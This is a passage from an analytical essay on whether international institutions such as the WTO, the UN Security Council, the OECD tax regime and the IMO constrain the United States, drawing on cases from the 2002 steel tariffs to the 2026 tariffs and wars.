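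The timing suggests the threat worked, but there are other explanations. Bush said the tariffs had achieved their purpose. Steel companies had merged and cut costs while the tariffs protected them, and the market was recovering. The tariffs also faced opposition at home. Companies that buy steel commissioned a study that attributed the loss of 200,000 American jobs in 2002 to higher steel prices. Steel producers disputed the figure, but car-parts makers and other manufacturers also had electoral influence, especially in Michigan. In September 2003 the US International Trade Commission estimated that the tariffs had caused a small net loss to the economy of about $30 million.

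These explanations are compatible. By late 2003, pressure from steel users and the industry's recovery had probably reduced what Bush stood to gain from keeping the tariffs, so the threat of European retaliation could then be enough to change his decision. Domestic pressure alone does not easily explain why he lifted them within a month of the final ruling and days before the penalties were due.

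But the tariffs had by then been in force for more than twenty months, and the United States paid no compensation for them. WTO remedies normally apply only to the future. Suppose a tariff gives a government a net gain of 10 a month and retaliation would cost it 15 a month. If the case takes twenty months, the government can gain 200 and remove the tariff the day before retaliation begins. The rules shortened the breach, but they did little to discourage a government that wanted only temporary protection.

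### The steel tariffs of 2018

In March 2018 President Donald Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The United States at first exempted several allies, including Canada, Mexico and the EU, but extended the tariffs to those three in June.

This time, many of the injured countries retaliated without waiting for a ruling. The EU put tariffs on €2.8 billion of American goods, including bourbon and motorcycles. Canada put tariffs on goods worth 16.6 billion Canadian dollars, and Mexico and China each targeted about $3 billion. Together this was far more than the EU had threatened in 2003, yet Trump kept his tariffs. The size of the penalty therefore can't be the main reason Bush gave way and Trump did not.

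Retaliation did bring partial results. In May 2019 the United States lifted the tariffs on Canada and Mexico. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the committee responsible for trade, had warned that a new trade agreement with both countries would not pass Congress while the tariffs remained. Farmers in his state of Iowa were suffering from Mexican and Canadian retaliation. Issue linkage worked because Trump badly wanted the agreement. In October 2021 President Joe Biden reduced the breach without ending it by agreeing to let in a set quantity of European steel without the extra duty, and the EU suspended its own penalties.

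In December 2022 WTO panels ruled against US tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had defended the tariffs under an exception for national security, but the panels found no war or comparable emergency in international relations that would justify using it. The Biden administration rejected the rulings, said they would not lead it to remove the tariffs, and appealed in January 2023.

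A government that loses a WTO case can stop it by appealing, because the Appellate Body has no members left to hear the appeal. WTO members cannot authorise retaliation until they have adopted the panel's report, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. The Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom decide each case. Every WTO member must agree to new appointments, and the United States had blocked them for years, complaining that the body missed its deadlines and invented obligations that governments had never accepted. In December 2019 the number of members fell below three, and the last one left a year later. The EU, China and others set up their own arrangement for appeals in 2020, but the United States did not join.

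Countries that retaliated in 2018 argued that the American measures were really safeguards, which would have given those countries a right to respond quickly. In 2023 panels rejected this argument in cases against China and Turkey and ruled that their retaliation had broken the rules. China and Turkey also appealed to the empty Appellate Body, so the blockage stalled these rulings too.

The blockage was only one reason the tariffs survived. They had lasted more than four years before the first ruling, through three years of European retaliation. Trump believed in tariffs as a long-term policy, so he stood to lose more than Bush by giving them up, and Biden was close to the steelworkers' union. American steel users complained again, but the government let companies apply to import particular products without paying the tariff, which gave some of them a reason to seek an exemption instead of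 fighting the whole policy. The blockage did remove the deadline that had focused decision-makers' attention in 2003. In 2025 Trump ended the country exemptions and then doubled the steel tariff to 50 per cent for most suppliers.

### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Trump announced a 10 per cent tariff on all imports and higher rates for 60 countries. According to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026), these were the highest American tariffs in nearly a century. WTO members have promised to keep their tariffs within agreed ceilings and not to discriminate among fellow members. The new tariffs broke both promises unless the WTO's security exception covered them.

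Few governments retaliated. The main exception was China, which matched several American increases until the additional American tariffs on its goods reached 145 per cent and its own on American goods reached 125 per cent. It also restricted exports of rare earths, metals that car and weapons makers need. In May both governments cut their new tariffs by 115 percentage points, and in October they reached a further agreement in Kuala Lumpur.

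Canada put tariffs on about 30 billion Canadian dollars' worth of American goods in March 2025, before the United States imposed its global tariffs. It later added more but withdrew most of them in September. The EU drew up a retaliation list covering €93 billion of American exports but never used it. In July it accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its goods. European leaders feared a wider trade war and did not want to endanger American support for Ukraine. More than 20 trading partners opened their markets to American products or struck deals, according to the same News India Times report.

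This pattern fits the argument about outside options better than the argument for constraint. China gained the most by resisting because it controlled something American industry could not quickly replace. It could have cut off rare earths to a country outside the WTO just as easily, so most of the harm to the United States did not depend on its WTO membership. Reciprocity was also weak. Most members kept applying their normal tariffs to one another, which kept the trading system working but did not penalize Washington.

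The new deals that many governments negotiated with the United States after American breaches are poor evidence of how much those governments trust American promises. They were facing high tariffs, and a country may sign a deal it does not trust when refusing is worse.

American courts responded more slowly than Beijing but achieved more than the WTO. Five importers and 12 states sued in April 2025, arguing that the emergency powers law Trump had used did not allow tariffs. They won in two lower courts, and on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs by six votes to three (Popli, *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal*, 2026). The same day, Trump ordered officials to stop collecting them. Importers prepared for refunds of up to $175 billion (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Overturns “Reciprocal” and “Trafficking” Tariffs Imposed Under IEEPA*, 2026),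 and by August the government had processed nearly $100 billion (Open Magazine, *Why is the US Refunding $100 Billion in Trump Tariffs?*, 2026). The WTO offered importers no comparable refunds after the steel ruling of 2003.

The president still had other laws to use. Within days he introduced a 10 per cent surcharge under a provision that limits the rate to 15 per cent and the duration to 150 days unless Congress extends it (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs; Temporary Section 122 Surcharge Now Applies*, 2026). The surcharge was due to expire on 24 July. By then the administration had announced tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on 60 countries, accusing them of tolerating forced labour. China and Japan objected, and Australia's trade minister called the increases "completely unjustified", according to AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced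 labor* (2026).

On 25 November the administration proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, this time for producing more factory goods than markets demand. Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) reported that the tariffs could cover about three-fifths of American imports. The ruling left the steel tariffs in place because they rest on a different law, as Mondaq's *The IEEPA Tariffs Are Gone* (2026) explains.

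The Supreme Court's ruling thus cost the president money, delayed him, and took away his power to set almost any tariff overnight. The laws he has used since require investigations and hearings or impose strict limits. But the judges were enforcing an American statute, not a trade agreement. The importers could have brought the same case and won even if the United States had never joined the WTO. The ruling was therefore a consequence of the tariffs themselves rather than of breaking WTO rules. So was voters' anger over prices, which helped the Democrats win the midterm elections in November.

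The ruling also helped America's trading partners less than might be expected. They had made concessions in return for lower tariffs, and the American side of these deals rested on the law that the Court found insufficient, according to Mondaq's *What You Need To Know Today*. Yet the November proposal set rates of up to 15 per cent for the EU, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Taiwan, and tied many rates to existing deals. It also included higher rates of 20 per cent for the EU and 25 per cent for South Korea, which the administration could impose if it decided a partner was not keeping its commitments, according to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

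## Security Council approval and the price of fighting without it

The United Nations (UN) Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the approval of the Security Council. A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it. The United States could win most of its wars without anyone's permission, yet in the fifteen years after 1990 it sought backing from the Council, NATO or both for nearly all its military interventions. Its leaders must have thought that fighting without approval would put them at some disadvantage.

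Comparing UN members with outsiders, as we can for a tariff treaty, won't show what a state loses by fighting without Security Council approval. Almost every state belongs to the UN, and the ban on force binds the rest as customary law. We have to compare wars the Council approved with wars it didn't, and then estimate how much of the difference came from the vote.

### Why a state that can fight alone asks first

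Other governments can't be sure how far a powerful state means to go. An army sent to free Kuwait might march on to Baghdad or stay in the region for good. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that asking an international organisation (IO) for approval calms these fears because a government with modest aims can bear the process more easily than one bent on domination. The state has to drop aims it can't defend in public, bargain over wording, wait for a vote and then fight under closer scrutiny.

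Suppose a government wants only to free Kuwait and values that at 100. Going through the Council subtracts 20 for delay and concessions but adds 40 in foreign support, for a total of 120. A second government hopes to dominate the whole region, which it values at 300. A resolution that held it to freeing Kuwait would leave it with 120, so it would rather fight alone. If it could get the resolution and then exceed it, it would end up with 320 if its supporters stayed, but only 280 if they left. Asking for approval is therefore a reliable sign of modest aims only when supporters would desert a state that exceeded its mandate. Thompson accepts that an organisation usually can't hold a powerful state to its commitments.

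Security Council approval also helps persuade foreign voters, who know little about distant conflicts and look for a shortcut in judging them. In January 2003 two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. A coalition of friendly states can't reassure people in the same way, because its members already agree with the state that assembled them. Thompson takes this point from research on the US Congress, where a committee with varied opinions is more persuasive to the whole chamber than one full of enthusiasts.

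Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, agrees that states behave as if failing to win approval would hurt them, but doubts that law or morality is the reason. In his account, the Council's decisions mark an agreed limit on the use of American power. For example, ten governments might each be willing to deny the United States the use of airbases on their territory, but only if at least five others do the same, and they may disagree about which wars go too far. A Council vote gives all ten the same signal, even if Council members voted for selfish reasons, provided that each government expects the others to treat the result as the limit.

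*After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) takes a longer view of the same bargain. A state that emerges from a major war with overwhelming power can dominate the others, withdraw, or build an order that they will accept. To build such an order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither bully nor abandon them, by accepting rules that limit its own power. In return, it needs fewer resources to make others obey. The United States took this course after 1945.

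But the argument applies less well to war than to trade. Ikenberry concedes in *Is American Multilateralism in Decline?* that the incentive to act with others is weaker and more diffuse for using force. A trade agreement offers a specific material gain, while approval for a war mostly offers legitimacy, which may or may not bring practical help later. He regards the invasion of Iraq as proof that a determined president can disregard these incentives.

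### What approval is worth to a president

Security Council approval may also help a president at home. In 2004 the political scientists Terrence Chapman and Dan Reiter studied how much the president's approval rating rose at the start of each militarised dispute that the United States entered between 1945 and 2001. After allowing for other influences, they found that the rise was up to 9 percentage points larger when the Security Council supported the American action. Support from regional organisations or other parts of the UN had no comparable effect.

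Nine points is a large effect in politics, but the estimate rests on few cases because the Council seldom backed American force during the Cold War. The Council may also approve wars that Americans would have supported anyway, such as those against a clear aggressor. Controlling for the type of dispute only partly removes this problem.

Polls from the two wars with Iraq suggest a similar but smaller effect. In Gallup's polls, approval of George H. W. Bush rose by about 18 points when the Gulf War began in 1991, and approval of George W. Bush rose by about 13 points when the 2003 invasion began without Security Council approval. According to Ikenberry, 61 per cent of Americans had told pollsters before that invasion that the United States should not respond to a crisis alone if its allies withheld support. Many of them evidently changed their minds once the fighting started. Polls taken beforehand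 will not much deter a president who expects such a rise in approval.

### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq. American and British warships could have enforced it immediately, and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, wanted them to. James Baker, the US secretary of state, persuaded President Bush to wait, because he might lose Soviet support if he stopped ships without further approval. Ships kept passing through for weeks. The resolution that allowed enforcement, passed on 25 August, had stricter wording than the Americans had proposed.

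The Council did not approve the war itself until 29 November, when it passed Resolution 678 by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. The Soviet and French governments insisted on a pause for diplomacy, so the resolution gave Iraq until 15 January to leave Kuwait. Bush worried that the Iraqi army would use the time to dig in and that more Americans would die as a result.

Thompson counts almost forty countries that contributed personnel. Foreign governments also paid the United States $54 billion, nearly nine-tenths of the Pentagon's estimate of the war's cost. The foreign troops were more of a burden than a help, so the main benefits were political and financial.

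It is harder to say how much of this support depended on the vote. By November every European and Arab government in the coalition except Britain's had made Council approval a condition of backing an attack, as had Canada and the Soviet Union. Some may have been bargaining, and Baker was offering concessions and payments for votes. But Egypt and Turkey urged him to get resolutions because they feared opposition at home, which is a good reason to think they meant what they said.

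Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates paid about $37 billion of the $54 billion that other countries contributed to the war. Iraq had occupied Kuwait and endangered the other two, so all three would probably have paid for their own defence whatever the Council decided. Japan and Germany paid about $16.5 billion. Both had strong domestic objections to taking part in foreign wars, and UN approval made a contribution much easier to justify. In money alone, Resolution 678 was therefore worth at most about $17 billion to the United States, and probably less, since Japan and Germany also depended on American protection.

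In return, the United States accepted limits on its actions. The war started later than the military needed, and Bush stopped after freeing Kuwait although many Americans wanted Saddam Hussein gone. Bush later wrote that occupying Iraq would have gone far beyond what the resolutions allowed. But he also feared a costly occupation and a regional power vacuum, and might have decided against marching on Baghdad for those reasons alone.

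### The invasion of Iraq in 2003

In November 2002 the Council voted unanimously to give Iraq a final chance to disarm. The following March, the United States, Britain and Spain gave up trying to pass another resolution that would have cleared the way for war. Only Bulgaria had openly joined them, which left them five votes short, and France had promised a veto.

About 45,000 British, 2,000 Australian and 200 Polish troops joined the invasion. More countries sent contingents afterwards, but most were small, and nobody reimbursed Washington as the Gulf states, Japan and Germany had done for the 1991 war. By 2011 the war had cost the United States roughly $800 billion. Most of that went on an occupation, which the 1991 war had not required, so the costs of the two wars aren't comparable. At a conference in Madrid in October 2003, other donors pledged about $13 billion to rebuild Iraq, though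 much of this was in loans.

Turkey shows most clearly what the lack of Security Council approval changed. In 1991 its government let American aircraft bomb Iraq from Turkish bases. In 2003 the United States wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front, and offered billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, but 19 members abstained and the motion fell three votes short of the required majority. The Turkish constitution lets parliament admit foreign troops when their mission is legitimate under international law, and President Ahmet Necdet Sezer had argued that legitimacy required another UN resolution.

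Most Turks opposed the war itself, and many officials feared that it would lead to a Kurdish state on their border. Council approval would not have removed either objection, but it needed to change only three votes, and it would have taken away an argument that the head of state was making in public. Turkey's refusal was therefore probably a result of acting without approval, even though most of the opposition was to the war. An American division was delayed because it had to sail from the Turkish coast to Kuwait, but Saddam still lost Baghdad within three weeks of the invasion.

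India's case shows that Security Council approval may not bring in more troops if it comes late. In July 2003 the Indian government turned down an American request for a division of troops but said it could consider sending one under an explicit UN mandate. In October the Council unanimously authorised a multinational force for Iraq. India still sent no troops, and neither did France, Germany or Russia. By then an insurgency was under way and a bomb had destroyed the UN's headquarters in Baghdad. India may have meant its condition in July and found the mission too dangerous by October, or the missing mandate may have been a polite excuse all along.

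### Kosovo without the Council

NATO's war over Kosovo suggests that fighting without Security Council approval does not in itself bring serious consequences. In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop attacks on Kosovo's Albanian population. It acted without a resolution authorising the campaign because Russia and China would have vetoed one.

All nineteen NATO governments backed the war, and most contributed aircraft or other forces. Two days into the bombing, Russia asked the Council to demand an end to it and lost by twelve votes to three. Russia suspended its cooperation with NATO but did not stop the campaign, and after 78 days Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw from Kosovo. The Council then authorised an international peacekeeping force. European states supplied most of the troops, and Russia sent some.

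Gerhard Schröder and Jacques Chirac led Germany and France during both the Kosovo war in 1999 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Schröder sent German aircraft into combat over Yugoslavia without Council approval, but refused to support an invasion of Iraq even if the Council approved it. The French air force also took a large part in the Kosovo campaign. Neither leader can have regarded Council approval as indispensable, so much of their opposition to the Iraq war must have concerned the war itself rather than the lack of approval.

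NATO partly took the Council's place in Kosovo, so the case does not prove that approval is worthless. The agreement of nineteen governments reassured many Europeans that the United States was not using the war to extend its own power. It reassured Moscow and Beijing much less, as we'd expect if approval from like-minded states carries little information for everyone else. To keep its allies' support, the United States had to change which targets it bombed and how hard. Brooks and Wohlforth report that Washington found this so frustrating that it turned down almost all NATO members' offers of military help in Afghanistan in 2001.

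The case fits Voeten's theory poorly, since other states did not join in resisting American power even though there was no resolution. He could answer that the lopsided defeat of the Russian motion showed governments that most of the Council did not think the United States had crossed the line. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the Council's failure to condemn a war can then count as permission, just as a resolution can.

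### Soft balancing

Some realists expected unilateral wars to bring a slower and wider form of resistance. States have traditionally answered a dominant power by building up arms and forming alliances. No state did this against the United States after the Cold War. Brooks and Wohlforth explain that the United States was far from the other major powers, which worried more about their neighbours, and that its lead was too great for any likely coalition to match. Earlier coalitions had formed to stop a state from becoming dominant, but the United States already was. Nuclear weapons also protected the other major powers from conquest.

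The political scientists Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued that states were instead using milder means, which they called soft balancing. Pape's examples were denying territory to American forces, using diplomatic procedure to delay a war, and forming trading blocs that exclude the United States. Paul pointed to limited arms build-ups and informal security understandings, which could become a real alliance if American conduct grew more threatening. On this view, Turkey's parliament and France's diplomats both made the invasion of Iraq harder, and further unilateral wars would meet more such resistance.

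Brooks and Wohlforth object that almost anything that inconveniences Washington can be called soft balancing after the fact. They checked whether fear of American power was behind four developments that supporters of the theory cite, and in three they found no sign that American unilateralism played a part. Russia helped Iran's nuclear programme for money. Its partnerships with China and India grew out of arms sales and local security problems. The European Union was building up joint forces because it had been unable to handle the wars in the Balkans.

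The remaining case was the opposition to the Iraq war. Brooks and Wohlforth point to objections to the war itself, Schröder's need for left-wing votes and Chirac's weak position. Chirac had won only 19 per cent in the first round of the previous year's election, and he did not want Schröder to take the lead in Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth add that France had hoped to avoid a public fight at the UN, and that the fight happened only because Tony Blair, the British prime minister, insisted on seeking another resolution for domestic reasons.

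This explains French and German motives convincingly, but Blair's role counts against the conclusion that procedure hardly mattered. He wanted the resolution because British voters did. In a MORI poll that January, about six in ten Britons said they would support joining an American-led war with UN approval, and only about 15 per cent said they would without it. Both questions were about the same war, so UN approval must explain most of the gap. Britain, America's most important ally, therefore had a strong reason to ask for delay, and Washington spent weeks on a resolution it did not think it needed. Blair still went to war without it, and a majority of Britons supported him once the fighting began.

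### Whether lost legitimacy accumulates

The damage might also build up slowly. Constructivists argue that other states follow American leadership partly out of habit, because they regard it as legitimate, and that repeated unilateral acts could break the habit. Washington would then have to offer rewards or use coercion each time it wanted their cooperation.

Brooks and Wohlforth reply that a government can make up for a missing vote by consulting allies properly and by doing things that benefit everyone. The Bush administration did little of either. Its senior officials visited key allies less often than their recent predecessors had, and a French diplomat recalled learning of the new American doctrine of preventive war by downloading it from the White House website. The United States might have lost less goodwill over Iraq if it had treated its allies more courteously. Yet consultation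 takes time and foreign aid takes money, so the lack of approval still burdens a government that relies on them.

A powerful state may also change the rules by breaking with them. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan without asking the Council to authorise the invasion, arguing that self-defence covers attacks on states that harbour terrorists. Resolution 1373, which the Council passed that September, recalls the right of self-defence and requires states to deny terrorists money and refuge. Brooks and Wohlforth overstate the resolution when they treat it as endorsing this broader rule, because it does not specify when a state may invade another for failing to meet those requirements. Still, few governments objected to the invasion, and many later sent troops.

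### Ukraine and American force since 2025

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 drew a far harsher response than the invasion of Iraq. In March the UN General Assembly condemned Russia's invasion by 141 votes to 5. Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, restricted trade and armed Ukraine. Finland and Sweden gave up decades of neutrality or non-alignment and joined NATO.

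The lack of Council approval can't explain why governments imposed sanctions on Russia, because the United States also lacked approval when it invaded Iraq in 2003 and no government imposed sanctions on it. Russia was trying to annex its neighbour's land, and European governments feared that they might be next. A Council resolution approving the invasion would not have calmed them, even if one had been imaginable. The Charter's ban on conquest may have helped by giving governments a common ground for action, but most of those that voted to condemn Russia imposed no sanctions. Only about forty countries did. India, which abstained, had bought almost no Russian oil before the war and came to rely on it for more than a third of its crude imports, while China bought oil and gas that others refused. Three and a half years into the war, Hathaway and Patrick (2025) wrote in *Is the Prohibition on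 the Use of Force Collapsing?* that Vladimir Putin might be close to a settlement that left Russia with much of the land it had seized.

Hathaway and Patrick credit the ban on force with making conquest rare, though they acknowledge that nuclear weapons and trade also restrained the great powers. They find that the ban seriously limits smaller states but leaves major powers, especially the United States, considerable room to use force. Recent American conduct supports this finding. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites without seeking Security Council approval. Three days later, its NATO allies promised President Trump a large increase in military spending, and in September Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran. In January 2026 American forces attacked Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him out of the country.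 Several Latin American governments condemned the raid, but none imposed sanctions on the United States.

Allies have sometimes withheld practical help. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because officials believed that American strikes on them were illegal. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, Spain refused to let American forces use its bases for the attack, citing the UN Charter. Britain also refused at first, then allowed strikes from its bases for limited defensive purposes. Germany and others later declined to send warships when Trump asked for help reopening the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

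These refusals resemble Turkey's in 2003. They made the operations more awkward, and they came from governments that mostly disliked the policy as well as its legal basis. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, campaigned against the war, so a Council resolution might not have changed his mind. The British case is better evidence that acting without legal authority can lose a state its allies' help, because Britain distinguished between attack and defence, as the Charter does. None of the refusals stopped the United States from fighting, and Trump responded to Spain's by threatening to cut off all trade with it.

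## Vetoes, exemptions and threats inside institutions

Great powers help write most of the rules meant to restrain them, so they can often ensure that breaking a rule has few consequences for them. They can veto penalties, negotiate an exemption, or threaten the members who would otherwise adopt or enforce a rule. Each method lets a state escape a particular rule while remaining a member, and the United States has used all three.

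### Whether institutions only mirror power

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, gave the realist case for expecting such escapes. He argued that the strongest states create institutions to keep or increase their share of world power, and that the rules reflect what those states already want. Knowing the rules would therefore add almost nothing to a prediction based on which states are powerful and what they want. He concluded that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior".

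His main example was NATO. He agreed that it helped prevent a third world war, but he attributed the peace to the balance of power between the United States and the Soviet Union. He saw NATO as the tool Washington used to manage its side of that balance, and he expected it to disappear or take a new form now that the Soviet Union had collapsed.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, replied that this does not explain why governments create institutions. Governments spend money and stake their reputations on NATO and the GATT, which would make little sense if these bodies had no effect. Keohane and Martin accepted that institutions rest on power and interest, but claimed that two situations with the same balance of power and the same interests can turn out differently if only one of them has an institution.

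One of their examples is the Falklands War. After Argentina invaded the British-ruled islands in 1982, Britain asked other countries to impose sanctions. Other members of the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, were arguing with Britain over its budget contributions, and they linked the two issues. They imposed sanctions much sooner than Japan, which at first refused and later took only minor steps. But Italy and Ireland dropped out within weeks. The case also shows an institution helping a fairly strong state get its way rather than holding it back.

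Keohane and Martin suggested separating the effect of institutions from that of power by looking for cases in which power shifts quickly while institutions stay much the same. NATO after the Cold War is such a case, because its main opponent collapsed but the alliance kept its members and took in new ones. Mearsheimer could answer that NATO had taken a new form, as he had said it might, but a prediction that allows for both collapse and adaptation is hard to refute.

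He also replied that institutionalism had been "swallowed up" by realism because it admitted that institutions work only together with power. Logan quotes this verdict with approval in *The (Perpetually) False Promise of International Institutions*. Whichever school explains it better, a rule can outlast the interests that produced it. The United States pushed for stronger dispute procedures in the trade talks that created the WTO, and in 2003 the EU used those procedures against American steel tariffs.

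### How a strong state can make others join

Weaker states may have less choice about joining an institution than their membership suggests. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that a powerful state can go ahead with a few partners and thereby end the status quo that the other states preferred.

Gruber's examples include the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The United States and Canada already had a free trade agreement, which could draw investment away from Mexico. Suppose Mexico's original position was worth 50 to it, that agreement reduced this to 30, and joining would raise it to 40. Mexico would join voluntarily, without anyone needing to threaten it, even though it would have preferred no agreement at all.

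The Mexican government also wanted a treaty that would make its market reforms hard to reverse, so it may have preferred NAFTA to its original position. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised Gruber's insight into why states join institutions but disagreed with his explanation of why institutions have grown stronger and more numerous.

Even a regime that a weaker state joined reluctantly may give it some leverage over the stronger one. NAFTA required the United States to admit Mexican lorries, but Washington kept most of them out, and in 2001 a NAFTA panel ruled against it. The United States was slow to comply, and in 2009, after Congress ended a trial scheme for admitting the lorries, Mexico put tariffs on about $2.4 billion of American goods. In 2011 the two governments agreed to reopen the border to Mexican lorries. NAFTA had given Mexico the ruling and the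 right to retaliate, though Mexico needed ten years after the ruling to get a result.

### The veto and the Nicaragua judgment

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the Central Intelligence Agency had mines laid in Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued the United States in 1984 at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court. The United States argued that the Court had no jurisdiction, and stopped taking part in the case after the judges ruled that it did.

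In *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the International Court of Justice ruled in June 1986, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had a duty to stop its unlawful acts against Nicaragua immediately. It found by the same margin that the US attacks and trade embargo had broken a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries.

Under the UN Charter, a state that wins at the Court can ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so, and on 28 October the Council voted on a draft resolution that, according to Security Council Report's *S/18428*, called for full and immediate compliance. United Nations records show that eleven members voted in favour, three abstained, including Washington's close allies Britain and France, and the United States vetoed the resolution. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes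 on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcing judgments.

The ruling did not noticeably change American policy. The House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the contras two days before the judgment, and the Senate followed in August, knowing what the Court had decided. Reagan signed the law ten days before the October veto. According to the UN Security Council record, a speaker, evidently the American delegate, cited that law while arguing that nothing in the Charter created consent to the Court's jurisdiction.

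Congress refused further military aid to the contras in 1988, but many of its members had opposed the war for years, and Congress had already cut off military aid once, in 1984. Nicaragua elected a government friendlier to Washington in 1990, and that government dropped the claim for compensation in 1991.

The United States would probably have escaped a penalty even without the veto. The Council could have demanded compliance and perhaps ordered sanctions, but few governments would have risked their trade with the United States over Nicaragua. The veto spared them from having to choose between enforcing the judgment and protecting that trade. Using it also embarrassed the United States, whose delegate had to vote alone against a judgment of the UN's own court. That embarrassment was a consequence of UN membership, but a minor one for a government that regarded the contra war as part of its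 struggle with the Soviet Union.

### American companies and the global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, ran the talks. GGI's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) explains who collects the difference when a company pays less. The low-tax country can charge a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the country where the parent company is based can collect the difference. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the company operates can.

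Suppose a subsidiary earns $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. It pays $5 million there and, leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment, still owes $10 million to one government or another. The last of the three rules was meant to deal with countries that stayed out by making their companies pay the tax to other governments.

The United States never adopted the OECD rules. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the 2021 agreement had no force there, and Republicans in Congress drafted an extra tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. They dropped it in June, after the other members of the G7 group of rich democracies agreed to exempt companies with an American parent from top-up tax under the second and third rules. The wider group of countries accepted the exemption in January 2026, so only the low-tax country itself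 can now collect the missing $10 million.

The justification is that the United States already taxes its companies' foreign profits. Armitage and Perez (2026), in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*, put the rate at about 14 per cent, close to the OECD minimum. But the American system lets a company average its taxes across countries. If it earns $100 million in one country taxed at 5 per cent and $100 million in another taxed at 25 per cent, its average is 15 per cent and it will usually owe nothing more at home. The OECD rules apply to each country separately and would require another $10 million in tax on the profits from the first.

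Countries continued to apply the tax after American companies were exempted. GGI, a network of advisory firms, counted more than 60 countries applying it by August 2026. In September the OECD group published further rules, including one that should make it harder for low-tax countries to favour American companies. Such a country might charge its top-up tax only on companies that would otherwise pay another government, which would spare the exempt American ones. Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026) reports that such a tax will generally not count towards the 15 per cent. Companies from elsewhere could then have to pay twice, which would give them a reason to avoid that country.

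American companies therefore still face domestic top-up taxes abroad, but this is a poor example of a regime constraining a great power. The companies pay because they do business in those countries, and they would pay the same if the United States had never joined the talks. The American government kept its own tax law and gave up only a retaliatory tax it had not yet enacted.

### When an exemption is worth granting

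Other members may still be wise to grant an exemption. They should compare the regime that includes the exemption with the best regime they could get without the exemption.

The Security Council veto passes this comparison easily. When smaller states objected to the veto at the 1945 San Francisco conference that wrote the UN Charter, Senator Tom Connally, a member of the American delegation, tore up a copy of the draft to show them what they would be doing if they rejected it. The Soviet Union also insisted on the veto. The United States had never joined the League of Nations, and a new organisation without either power could have done little to keep the peace.

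The minimum tax is a closer case because its rules could work without American participation. Suppose the tax is worth 100 a year to the other countries if they apply it to everyone, and 80 if they grant the United States an exemption. They should refuse the exemption. But if refusing brings American retaliation that costs them 40, they are left with 60 and should accept. As in Gruber's argument, the powerful state has made the alternative worse. The other countries then have to grant the exemption to keep the regime, but only because the state that benefits from it can retaliate if they refuse.

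The veto left American duties towards Nicaragua in place, so the judges could find a breach and other governments could cite it. An exemption removes the duty itself, so an American company that pays 5 per cent tax in some country may now be fully complying with the international rules. Exemptions can therefore raise a regime's compliance rate while reducing its depth.

### American threats over shipping emissions

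The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, gives no country a veto. In April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The framework would set gradually tighter limits on emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded them. Part of the money would reward cleaner ships and help vulnerable countries. The rules would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tons, which produce more than 85 per cent of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

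Formal adoption, planned for October 2025, needed a two-thirds majority. The Trump administration threatened port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and sanctions on officials for countries that voted in favour. Blueconomy's *Shipping, l'Imo rinvia ancora la tassa globale sulle emissioni delle navi* cites a Financial Times report that the threats included measures against Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. These three register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage, so they depend heavily on access to foreign ports.

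The members voted by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, to adjourn for a year before any vote on adoption. Adjourning needed only a simple majority. China had supported the plan in April but voted to adjourn. Greece and Cyprus abstained, although the EU wanted to go ahead.

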